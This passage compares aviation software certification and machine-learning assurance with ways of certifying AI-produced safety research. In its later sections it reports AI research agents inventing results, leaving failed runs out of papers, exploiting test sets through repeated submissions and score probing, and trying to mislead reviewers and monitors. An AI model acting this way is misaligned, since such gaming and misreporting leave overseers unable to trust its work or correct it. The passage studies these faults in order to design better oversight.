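Four of the five faults with a known or probable origin began in the requirements or before them. Rushby similarly concluded, from incident reports and anecdotal evidence, that improper requirements caused essentially all failures of flight software and that programming errors caused none. The 737 MAX warning is a later exception.

A larger sample comes from a 1993 study by Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially dangerous errors arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because people misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Few were coding slips within a single module.

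The predominance of bad requirements is some evidence that verification works. It doesn't show that coding errors are rare or that developers could safely check code less. Lutz studied errors found during integration and system testing, after earlier tests had already removed many of the simpler ones. Accidents are an even more selective sample, because they involve only what got past every check. If verification catches most coding errors and nothing comparable catches bad requirements, bad requirements will dominate the accident reports however common each kind was to begin with.

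The count also depends on how errors are classified. An engineer could call the unprotected variable on Ariane 5 a coding error, since a programmer could have guarded it with a few lines of code, or a requirements error, since nobody had specified the range it had to handle. Almost any omission in a program can be blamed on a missing requirement in hindsight.

There is hardly any public evidence on whether the stricter levels produce better code. The best-known comparison comes from Andy German, who reported in 2003 on the analysis of software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Using tools that examine code without running it, analysts found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software. The programming language seemed to matter more. C had consistently high anomaly rates, while SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, had the lowest.

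This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a large difference would have been surprising. Under DO-178B, Level A had only one more objective than Level B (66 against 65), along with more independent checking. An anomaly is also only a suspicious feature of the code and need not be dangerous. But the finding does not support the idea that Level A code is a hundred times more reliable than Level B code.

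Daniels proposed a direct experiment in 2014. One team would take an existing open-source program and verify it to Level D. A second would verify the same program to Level C, then do the extra work for Levels B and A, and the researchers would compare the defects found at each stage with the effort spent. The results could show which objectives find enough faults in code to justify the effort. They would show much less about the errors behind the Warsaw and 737 MAX accidents, because the open-source program would not be part of an aircraft and would have no hazard assessment that could be wrong.

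## How aviation is adapting its rules to machine-learned components

Suppose the spoiler team wants to handle flooded runways by adding a camera that recognises standing water. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show water, so the team collects thousands of photographs, labels each one wet or dry, and trains a neural network on them. A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, typically sets any negative sum to zero, and repeats this over several layers. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the network's answers match most of the labels.

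### Which steps fail

The team can still write a high-level requirement, such as reporting standing water in at least 98% of the images that show it. It cannot write low-level requirements in the usual sense, detailed enough to code from, because no such requirement would specify that a particular weight should be 0.37 rather than 0.41. A reviewer therefore has no requirement to check the weight against.

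Trace links also lose most of their value. The source code is a short loop of multiplications and additions that could just as well run a network for recognising cats. An engineer can link the water requirement to that loop, but the link doesn't show how the network detects water. Tracing from the code back to the requirements will not find unwanted behaviour either. If most of the wet photographs came from one airport, the network might have learned to recognise that airport's runway markings, and nothing in the code would show it.

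Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve full structural coverage, because every input passes through the whole network. Even MC/DC adds little, because the main decision in the code, whether a sum is negative, has only one condition, and one photograph will usually make it true in some parts of the network and false in others.

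A reviewer who reads `speed > 72` knows what the program will do at every speed. If a network classifies 10,000 photographs correctly, the reviewer can only estimate how often it will be right on similar photographs. The link between requirement and behaviour is therefore statistical, though the network itself is not random. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs. The varying answers that Zietsman notes are a problem with language models, not with a fixed image classifier.

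### The W-shaped process

EASA calls its answer learning assurance. It extends development assurance to the learning process, and adds that the model must also perform well on inputs it did not meet in training. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE is writing a standard on the same lines, which will carry two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. Both organisations replace the V of conventional development with a W:

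1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component and define the conditions in which it will operate.
2. They collect, label and check the data.
3. They design and train the model.
4. They verify the trained model on data it has not seen.
5. They write an exact description of the trained model, which forms the middle peak of the W.
6. Programmers implement that description on the aircraft's computer, following DO-178C.
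7. Engineers verify that the deployed model behaves like the trained one, and integrate it with the rest of the system.

The operating conditions in the first step need as much care as any requirement. For the water camera, they might include daylight, a clean lens, and asphalt or concrete runways. If nobody lists melting snow, the team will neither collect pictures of it nor test for it. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to derive the component's domain from the system's and keep the two traceable.

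Requirements on data partly replace low-level requirements. The camera has to cover 40 combinations of two surfaces, four kinds of light and five depths of water, and an engineer can spot a combination with no photographs as easily as an empty cell in a trace table. EASA's objectives also cover the accuracy of labels and the separation of training data from test data. If neighbouring frames from one landing ended up in both sets, the network would be tested on images almost identical to some it was trained on. Engineers must also be able to trace each version of the model to the data and training run that produced it.

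### Statistical performance bounds

EASA asks developers to put a number on how much worse a model could do on new inputs than it did in testing. One simple way uses a standard result in statistics. If *n* test images are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the images in service, then with 95% confidence

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 100 errors in 10,000 images, the observed error rate is 1% and the upper bound is about 2.2%. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the bound allows about 800 wrong answers an hour. Even at Level C, the target is on the order of one failure in 100,000 hours.

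The team therefore can't rely on single images. It could require agreement between many images, or between the camera and another sensor. But the errors wouldn't be independent, because glare that hides a puddle in one frame will probably hide it in the next. The bound also doesn't hold if service conditions differ from the test conditions, however many images the team used.

### Matching the deployed model to the trained one

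Developers train models on powerful computers, then run them on small ones that may store numbers less precisely. Even the order of operations can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1.

A developer could repeat every test on the aircraft's computer, or reproduce the training software's arithmetic exactly, which is expensive and works for only one version of that software. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose an error budget as an alternative. Let *R* be the largest error the requirements allow, *E* the trained model's largest error on the test data, and ε the largest difference between the trained and deployed models' outputs on the same data. The deployed model's largest error is then at most *E* + ε, so it meets the requirement if

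ε ≤ R − E.

If a network's estimate of water depth may be wrong by at most 3 millimetres, and the trained version's error never exceeds 2.4 millimetres, the deployed version's estimate can differ from the trained version's by up to 0.6 millimetres. Valot and colleagues derive similar limits for other measures, such as average error.

They also define four levels of detail for the description in the middle of the W. The first gives only the mathematics. The second adds how the computer represents numbers, the third fixes the order of every operation, and the fourth assigns operations to particular hardware so that the outputs match exactly. More detail allows fewer discrepancies but takes more work. In their industrial examples, deployed models could keep the required properties even at reduced precision. The budget covers only the inputs in the test data, so any gap in that data is also a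 gap in the budget.

### Monitors that run in flight

A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks whether the model is working within its domain and switches to a safe alternative if it is not. For a numerical input, the monitor can be a simple range check, like the one in DRV-1, the spoiler requirement to reject wheel speeds outside 0 to 250 knots. A range check is nearly useless for a camera, because photographs of snow and pale concrete have similar pixel values. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* therefore treats the detection of unfamiliar inputs as a separate problem, with a camera system that looks for other aircraft as its example.

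A monitor written as conventional software can follow the normal DO-178C process. The team still has to show that the monitor catches enough of the model's errors and the fallback is safe. If the water camera stops working, the spoiler controller can go back to relying on its struts and wheel speed. A drone that depends on a network to avoid a collision may have no equally good fallback.

### The collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu

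The ACAS Xu system tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for a grid of possible encounters and stored the results in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which is too large for many avionics computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks that imitate the table and together take up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right). The system picks the advice with the lowest score. A network has six layers of 50 units each and 13,305 learned numbers. Each of its 300 units either passes on a positive sum or outputs zero, so there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and one test could run every line of the code while trying only one of them.

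Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues built a prover for such networks and described it in *Reluplex* (2017). One property they checked was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved this for all 42 networks they tried it on, but only for distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more, so the two would meet in less than a second. The networks accept distances up to 60,760 feet, and the proof does not cover distances outside that 300-foot range.

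Another property required the network to repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict" when a drone had already received "weak left" and had plenty of vertical separation from the other aircraft. The prover found an input for which the network advised neither. Tests at the table's grid points could easily have missed this, because the network also has to give advice for inputs between those points.

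These proofs assume that the network uses exact arithmetic. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard later showed, with image classifiers, that rounding can make a network violate a property that a verification tool has reported as proven. A developer could limit the problem by setting a maximum error, ε, for the deployed scores. If every deployed score is within ε of the trained network's score, the advice can change only where the two best scores are within 2ε of each other.

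ACAS Xu is easier to verify than the water camera in almost every respect. Each of its five inputs has a defined range, the training data cover those ranges evenly, and the original table gives the right answer at every grid point. Even so, a network doing this job might not qualify for approval soon, because regulators are starting with less critical functions. Developers write the software for TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, to Level B.

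### Where the rules stand in December 2026

EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of its AI working group, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave an earlier target of June 2026 and reported that the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. The first issue will cover models trained on labelled examples, in aircraft and in air traffic control, but not information security or human factors. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, will not be covered until the second issue. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information and worked examples in June 2027.

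EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, partly to carry out the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will connect the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA applies its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions, extra requirements for features that the normal rules do not cover. Its latest draft guidance, from June 2026, extends to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no person present.

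The FAA has instead worked from individual applications toward general rules. Its 2024 roadmap sets out principles, not detailed requirements, and the agency settles new questions case by case in issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace issue paper for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose a Level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The two then agreed on how Collins would show compliance.

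The table combines Bezzecchi and colleagues' account, EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, and the committee's description of its draft.

| Use | EASA | ED-324, first issue (draft) | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model at Level C or D, trained in advance on labelled examples | Case by case | Covered | Case by case, starting with low-risk functions |
| The same model at Level A or B | Not accepted at first | Excluded | After experience with less critical functions |
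| Model that keeps learning in service | Not permitted | Excluded | Outside the initial approvals |

A company may still retrain a model on the ground and install the new version as a controlled change. EASA separately grades AI systems by how much authority they have, from assisting a person to acting alone. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve systems that share decisions with people before 2035.

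### New evidence or a new basis for approval

Konstantin Dmitriev, Johann Schumann and Florian Holzapfel argued in 2021 that a low-criticality system containing a neural network can meet every objective of the existing standards, given certain assumptions about how developers build it. Similarly, the FAA's roadmap calls for new methods only where the existing ones are clearly insufficient. The Collins agreement supports this view, but it establishes what evidence to provide and provides little information about how the network will perform in service.

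Level D is the easiest place to make the argument, because the steps that a neural network undermines become objectives only at Level C.

Others want a new basis for certification. EUROCAE and SAE concluded in 2021 that traditional development assurance was not sufficient on its own for machine learning. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) goes further and calls a requirements-driven framework unsuitable for AI-based systems. According to the UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, EASA's case for a special condition is that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover the problems of learning from data.

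Both sides may be right about different networks. The old objectives fit much better when engineers have an independent source of expected results, which serves much like a detailed requirement. The ACAS Xu networks have such a source because they imitate a table, and the Collins network has one because it replaces a slower algorithm. For the water camera, engineers have only labelled photographs, and nobody can state the right answer for a new image without looking at it.

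The FAA also worries that the ED-324 draft relies too much on evidence about the development process and too little on evidence about the deployed model. It expects developers to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model, such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in input and behaviour outside the operating domain. This is reasonable, because a careful process is weaker evidence when no person designed the logic it produced. But measurements alone can support only modest claims about reliability, so they cannot replace evidence about the process for functions whose failure would be most dangerous. The ED-324 committee has dealt with that uncertainty by stopping at Level C, and has agreed no guidance for Levels A and B.

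## What carries over to safety research produced by AI

Suppose an AI system reports that it has built a deception detector. The detector reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes an answer. According to the report, the detector flags at least 90% of deceptive answers and at most 1% of honest ones, and it also works on model families (groups of related models from one developer) that the AI system did not use to develop it. A company that wants to rely on the detector can read the report and run the code, but neither will reveal an experiment that the AI system left out.

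### What a research certificate would assert

A certificate for AI-produced safety research could state that the claims follow from the recorded evidence, under criteria that someone set before seeing the results. It would name the models, data and code version, much as an aviation approval names a specific product.

A certificate could not assert that a future AI system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers cannot test an advanced AI by deploying it where it could do serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply about the system they care about. They also have to combine many results. If five studies of a model's honesty share the same flawed definition of a lie, all five could deserve certificates and the overall conclusion could still be wrong.

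DO-178C has a similar limit because it takes requirements as given, but aircraft manufacturers have an established process for validating those requirements. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people systematically get the equivalent judgements in AI safety wrong, and that the mistakes may not be discovered until after a dangerous system is in use. Aviation's methods are better suited to tasks with clear criteria, such as writing code for an experiment or measuring a detector's error rate.

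### Writing the detector's requirements

The company first has to define "deceptive", because real detectors catch some lies much better than others. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) almost perfectly distinguished truthful answers from lies the model was instructed to tell, but barely detected lies the model told without being instructed to. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes, which are simple detectors trained on activations, and found that they performed substantially better when aimed at particular types of deception.

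An impressive overall score can also hide poor performance at a strict limit. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification scored 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught only 18.9% of cases. The invented claim is therefore ambitious, and its requirements need to be precise:

| Label | Requirement | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
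| REQ-1 | An answer is deceptive if it contradicts what the model says when asked plainly. No test prompt tells the model to lie. | A test prompt tells the model to lie |
| REQ-2 | In each of four test families, A to D, the detector flags at least 90% of deceptive answers, at 95% confidence. | More than 21 misses in 300 deceptive answers, in any family |
| REQ-3 | In each test family, the detector flags at most 1% of honest answers, at 95% confidence. | More than 4 false alarms in 1,000 honest answers, in any family |
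| REQ-4 | The AI system uses no data from the test families to build or adjust the detector, and fixes its alarm threshold before the test. | Any such use, or a later change to the threshold |
| REQ-5 | The paper reports every run on the test families, including crashes. | The log contains a run that the paper omits |

The company stores these requirements as a baseline before anyone opens the test data. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) includes a similar brief for AI agents. Under that brief, the final test stays sealed until the method is fixed, agents may not drop failed runs, and an agent's own report does not count as proof of compliance.

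During development, the AI system finds that models from different families have activations of different sizes, so one detector cannot work on all of them directly. *Rift* (2026) had to convert each model's activations to a common form before testing a probe on other families. The AI system therefore adds a derived requirement, DRV-2, which lets the detector use 200 unlabelled answers from each new family to adjust its scale.

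DRV-2 conflicts with REQ-4 and changes the meaning of "not used to develop it". Under aviation's rule, someone outside the development work would have to review DRV-2, in this case a person who understands how the company will use the detector. That person might accept it but require the paper to mention the adjustment in its main claim.

### How many honest answers the test needs

Supporting the 1% limit at 95% confidence requires about 300 independent honest answers without a false alarm, by the 3/*p* rule for failure-free hours (the exact number is 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%). One false alarm in 100 answers would be an observed rate of exactly 1%, but it would support a limit of only about 4.7% at the same confidence.

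About 300 answers is the minimum, and it would be a harsh test. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would get through 300 answers without an alarm 74% of the time. It would do so in all four families only 30% of the time. With 1,000 answers per family and up to four false alarms allowed, the same detector would pass in all four about 99% of the time, and the test would still support the 1% limit. (Rewording ten questions a hundred times each would not produce 1,000 independent answers.)

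### What changes for code and for experiments

The methods used for flight software need little change for research code. Suppose a model returns blank answers to 400 of the 1,000 honest prompts, and the script that calculates the false alarm rate counts the blanks as honest answers that raised no alarm. Four false alarms would then appear to satisfy REQ-3, but only 600 answers are usable, and four false alarms among 600 do not support the limit in REQ-3. A tester working from REQ-3 would give the script some blank answers and expect an error.

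Experiments need larger changes:

| Practice | Research code | Experiment with a measurable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements first | State what each script must calculate | State the pass mark, sample size and test conditions |
| Requirements-based tests | Use small inputs with known answers | The experiment is the test, and its pass mark is statistical |
| Structural coverage | Find code that no test ran | Count the planned conditions that actually ran |
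| Traceability | Link requirements, code and tests | Link claims to raw logs, and every log back to the paper |
| Version control | Store the code and its libraries | Also store the data, model versions and random seeds |
| Correcting and retesting | Repeat as often as necessary | Use new test data for each attempt |

The last row matters most. A spoiler team that corrects a fault can rerun the same test, because the correct output at 73 knots is always ON. But a statistical test at 95% confidence can pass a detector exactly at the limit up to 5% of the time. If an AI system tries 20 such detectors on fresh data from one family, the chance that at least one passes can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The log therefore has to record the number of attempts.

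A controller that fails its tests cannot be approved for flight, but a paper about a failed experiment can still be certified. A paper reporting that the detector missed the 90% target can be entirely correct and useful.

### A trace table for the detector

The AI system now submits its paper. A reviewer builds this table, in which e41c is the label of the code version:

| Claim in the paper | Metric | Dataset | Code | Raw log | Figure |
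|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at least 90% of deceptive answers | Share flagged in each family | Test set 3, deceptive answers | e41c | Runs 21–23 | 1 |
| At most 1% false alarms | Share of honest answers flagged | Test set 3, honest answers | e41c | Runs 21–23 | 2 |
| Works on families not used in development | Overlap between development and test families | List of data sources | e41c | Data-loading log | 3 |
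| Still works when the model knows about the detector | **none** | **none** | **none** | **none** | **none** |
| **none** | Share flagged in family D | Test set 3, deceptive answers | e41c | Run 24 | **none** |

The reviewer traces forward and finds that the claim in the fourth row has no evidence. The AI system can run the missing experiment or delete the claim.

Tracing backward from the logs, the reviewer finds run 24, which the paper doesn't mention. In that run, the detector flagged only 62% of deceptive answers from family D. The spoiler team could delete code that had no requirement, but deleting run 24 would hide the failure. The paper has to report the run, and its main claim then fails REQ-2. The paper can still report that the detector met its limits in three families and failed in the fourth.

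This search works only if the log is complete, so the AI system must not be able to edit it. The company also assigns the remaining checks to people and tools that did not produce the work:

| Question | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| Does REQ-1 describe the deception that matters? | A researcher who will rely on the detector and did not help build it |
| Are the answers labelled correctly? | Two people, who label a random sample separately |
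| Does the scoring script follow the requirements? | Another company's AI model, which writes tests without seeing the script |
| Does the detector meet its limits? | An evaluation service that holds the sealed data |
| Does the paper report every run? | A program that compares the paper with the protected log |
| Do the results support the wording of the claims? | A named person who signs the certificate |

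Using another company's model reduces the risk of shared mistakes but does not remove it, as "When a tool, a proof or an AI model does the checking" explains.

### Faults in research written by AI

Problems like these are common in real AI-written papers. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026), ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to published or recent papers and set criteria for success. Nine AI agents were given the criteria, and each attempted all 15 projects. None of the 135 submissions met every criterion, and 114 failed the integrity checks. In 90 the paper did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work the agent had not done.

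In one project, an agent planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that copied its list of experiments from the launch script. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. This is the same mistake as taking a test's expected result from the code being tested. A checker built from the original plan would have found the four missing runs.

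OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity checks on 11 of its 15 papers, but six of the nine agents never passed. The counts depend on which AI model judges the papers. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a second model judged 30 of the submissions and passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6 of the same 30. The projects were in computational and physical science, so the rates for AI safety research could differ.

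Alfaqeeh and colleagues also examined individual numbers. Of 211 reported results that people labelled, 53 lacked support. Six of these were missing from the agents' files, and the other 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported the baseline method's score of 0.9992 as the score of its new method. The detector paper would have this fault if it reported a false alarm rate from a development family as the rate for family A.

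AI systems sometimes invent results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found papers describing extra experiments that never took place, although the writing agent was explicitly told not to include them. These tended to appear in the secondary analyses, where a reviewer is less likely to notice them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an evaluation by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve experiments failed to run properly and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

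Selective reporting is hard to detect from a finished paper alone. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that carry out research from start to finish. Both chose which experiments to report partly by their results on the test data, which makes a method look better than it is. An AI auditor judged whether the research had such flaws with 51% accuracy from the paper alone, about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. A later study by Luo and colleagues, cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, found a similar gap, 53.7% compared with 81.5%. These results are the best evidence that a certificate should depend on the records as well as the paper.

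Even an honest result may not be repeatable. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that AI coding agents' scores on one task varied so much that detecting the benefit of a better model took about 21 runs of each version. The highest scores came disproportionately from runs that broke the rules, so anyone choosing the best result needs to check which runs followed the rules before ranking them.

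### Automated alignment research

Two projects involving Anthropic have tested AI agents on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

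The agents also found ways to exploit the test. Some trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the right answers from how the score changed. The researchers had removed the answers from the agents' workspace but had not predicted any of these tricks.

The score of 0.97 would not qualify for a certificate under rules like REQ-4, because the agents could submit to the test as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this turned the test set into development data. When they tried two of the methods on new kinds of problem, one worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other only on mathematics. On a production-scale model, the improvement from one of the agents' best methods was within the noise. A certificate for the original result would therefore have to name the small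 models and the dataset, much as an aviation approval depends on stated operating conditions.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, added controls that resemble parts of DO-178C. Their agents looked for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery:

1. Before training, an agent writes a short paper on its method, with no results, and the system freezes it.
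2. One AI monitor reads the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checks that the code matches the paper.
3. Approval covers only that exact code, and any edit requires a new approval.
4. A separate program scores the trained model. It also holds a test that the agents never see.

The best-scoring methods beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten problems. Another monitor searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result.

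The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. Agents and monitors ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on high scores might manipulate the evaluation itself.

People still made the decisions that defined success, such as choosing the problems and benchmarks. The project compared the agents with 28 experienced human researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers worked on. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts.

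### Tools that link claims to evidence

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that checking a paper's numbers by searching for them in the result files accepts 87–95% of unsupported numbers, because most of them appear somewhere in the files. Their checker also compares the words around each number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then tries wrong values close to the reported one, such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583, and certifies the number only if none of them matches as well.

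The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and people agreed that 78 of these had the right source. It missed about half of the supported numbers, so failure to certify a number is not evidence of a fault. An AI model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. On results not used for tuning, the two methods agreed on 52 numbers, and 51 of them were correct. Using both is therefore better than relying on either alone, but they can confirm only where a number came from, not whether the experiment was sound.

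Other tools record the links while the work is under way:

- *ResearchLoop* (2026) lets a claim into a paper only after it passes a check of its evidence, and keeps blocked claims and negative results on record.
- *Paper Pilot* (2026) proposes linking every number, plot and claim to the code version, data, random seed and logs behind it.
- *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that records what a researcher asked an AI agent to do, what the agent chose, what someone checked and who accepted it.

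These are mostly designs and prototypes, with little evidence about the faults they catch. *TRACE* explicitly does not promise better research. VNVSPEC, Arief and colleagues' tool for linking requirements to tests, has a policy of reversing any change to its own code that breaks its requirements, but its records up to the version they studied show no case of this. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) does report measurements for its tool, which correctly judged how a piece of evidence related to a claim 67.6% of the time and identified 88.5% of the cases that needed human review.

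Recording everything is also burdensome. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) suggests basic labels for most files and detailed links only for selected claims, but leaves open how finely each field should divide its claims.

### Which checks become cheap

AI labour is much cheaper than human labour for work that both can do. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of the model, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Wen and colleagues' figure, which includes computing for the experiments, was about $22. At these prices, a company can afford checks that human teams often skip, such as repeating an experiment with 20 random seeds or having another model rewrite the scoring script from its requirements. Agents can also record every failed attempt automatically, so complete logs are cheap to keep. Once someone has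 written a program to compare a paper with those logs, running it costs almost nothing.

A person still has to check whatever these programs cannot settle. The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues scanned contained 14,577 numerical claims, or about 147 each. Their checker certifies about 23% of claims, which would leave 113 per paper. At three minutes each, checking them would take a person nearly six hours and cost about $850 at Chen and colleagues' rate. Good records reduce that cost. The checker certified 76% of the claims in GPT-6 Astra's papers, which would leave about 35 of 147 claims to check, or less than two hours of work.

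Nobody could give every AI-produced result this much attention. Half an hour on each of the 1,601 method papers in Chen and colleagues' project would take 800 hours and cost $120,000. Aviation's software levels set the amount of checking by the harm an error could do, and AI-produced research could be checked the same way. A result used only to choose the next experiment might need only automatic checks. If the company will use the detector to decide whether to release a model, people should review its definitions, data and unresolved claims.

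Some judgements still take a lot of human work at any level. The scientists working with Lee and colleagues made 112 edits to AI-drafted instructions and criteria before the agents could start. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents cannot exploit. In the detector example, an AI system can produce 1,000 honest answers per family overnight, but someone still has to decide whether REQ-1 covers the lies that would matter in use.

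### Aviation's rules for the documents that govern AI

Zietsman proposes applying aviation's requirements somewhere else. A neural network can't be traced to requirements line by line, but the documents that tell an AI system what to do are ordinary text, which people can review before the system starts. They include system prompts (standing instructions to a model), instruction files for coding agents and company policies. Zietsman wants each document to meet three conditions:

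- Every rule in it has a stated way of checking whether the system followed it.
- It names the changes that would make it invalid, and who must then review it.
- It specifies what evidence will show compliance, and how much is enough.

Zietsman scored 34 real documents against seven principles based on these ideas, each worth up to one point. Thirty-two scored below 3.5 out of 7. All 34 scored zero on one principle because none stated when it would need review.

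The second condition would clearly help in the detector example. The AI system's instructions could state that the requirements need review if a test family gets a new version, or if a developer starts training models to avoid the detector. Zietsman calls the latter an assumption limit, because the document can become invalid even if nobody edits it and no set date passes. Under the other two conditions, the instructions would also have had to define failure and name the protected log.

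Written requirements would not have stopped the AI system from leaving run 24 out of its paper. Lee and colleagues gave their agents detailed success conditions and rules of conduct, and most submissions still failed on integrity. Zietsman accepts that a complete document cannot control what an AI system does, and claims only that it gives people a clear trigger for review. That claim is reasonable, and checking a document takes little effort.

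The scores are weaker evidence. Zietsman both designed and applied the scale, and acknowledges that this is circular. On an earlier version with five principles, only 37% of documents scored below half. That rose to 94% on the seven-principle version, largely because every document scored zero on one of the two new principles. A document that had 2.5 points out of 5 then needed a perfect score on the other new principle to reach 3.5 out of 7. No data yet show that documents with higher scores lead to fewer failures. A company could test this by giving agents the same research tasks with either complete or incomplete instructions, then comparing how many unsupported claims and unreported runs result from each.

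## Where open-ended research does not fit the model

The company in the previous section could set pass marks for its deception detector because it already knew what the detector was for. A lot of AI safety research starts earlier, with a puzzling result or a worry that nobody has yet turned into a measurable claim. Requirements-based certification has six difficulties with such research, some much more serious than others.

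### When the requirement comes last

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned more generally. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives this as an example of empirical alignment research. A requirement written before the experiment would probably have been about code, and would not have covered the broader misalignment that made the result interesting. If certification needs requirements written in advance, it seems to be available only for research that finds what the researchers expected.

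Under DO-178C, developers can add requirements during design, as they did with DRV-1, the rule for a failed wheel speed sensor. They can also revise any requirement if they do so openly. Researchers can go further and split a project in two. They first explore freely and write down what they think they have found, then test it in a separate study with new data. For example, after noticing that a model trained on insecure code gives harmful answers, a team could require that it do so for at least 10% of 500 new questions, and that an otherwise identical model trained on secure code do so for at most 1%. The certificate would cover only the second study.

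The comparison with derived requirements is limited because DRV-1 sits below a system requirement that does not change, whereas a research discovery can overturn the top-level question. The detector's REQ-1 defines an answer as deceptive if it contradicts what the model says when asked plainly. If the researchers find that models mislead people mainly with true statements, they have to replace REQ-1 and every test built on it. Replacing them delays certification but seldom prevents it, and although the work is expensive, cheap AI labour reduces the cost.

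### Nobody outside the project supplies the safety requirements

A correct aircraft program is safe only if a separate safety process has supplied adequate requirements, as the reconstruction of DO-178C's argument showed. That process also sets the software level. Holloway and Graydon point out that if the process wrongly assigns Level D to software whose failure would be catastrophic, developers are more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them, even if they follow the standard.

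Research results can be reused for purposes that their original checks don't support, a problem aviation mostly avoids. Suppose an AI system runs a quick study to choose between two sets of instructions for a monitor, and the company runs only automatic checks on the study. Six months later another team cites it as a reason to release a model, although nobody decided to rely on it that heavily. A research certificate would therefore have to name the use it was issued for, and a more serious use would require more evidence.

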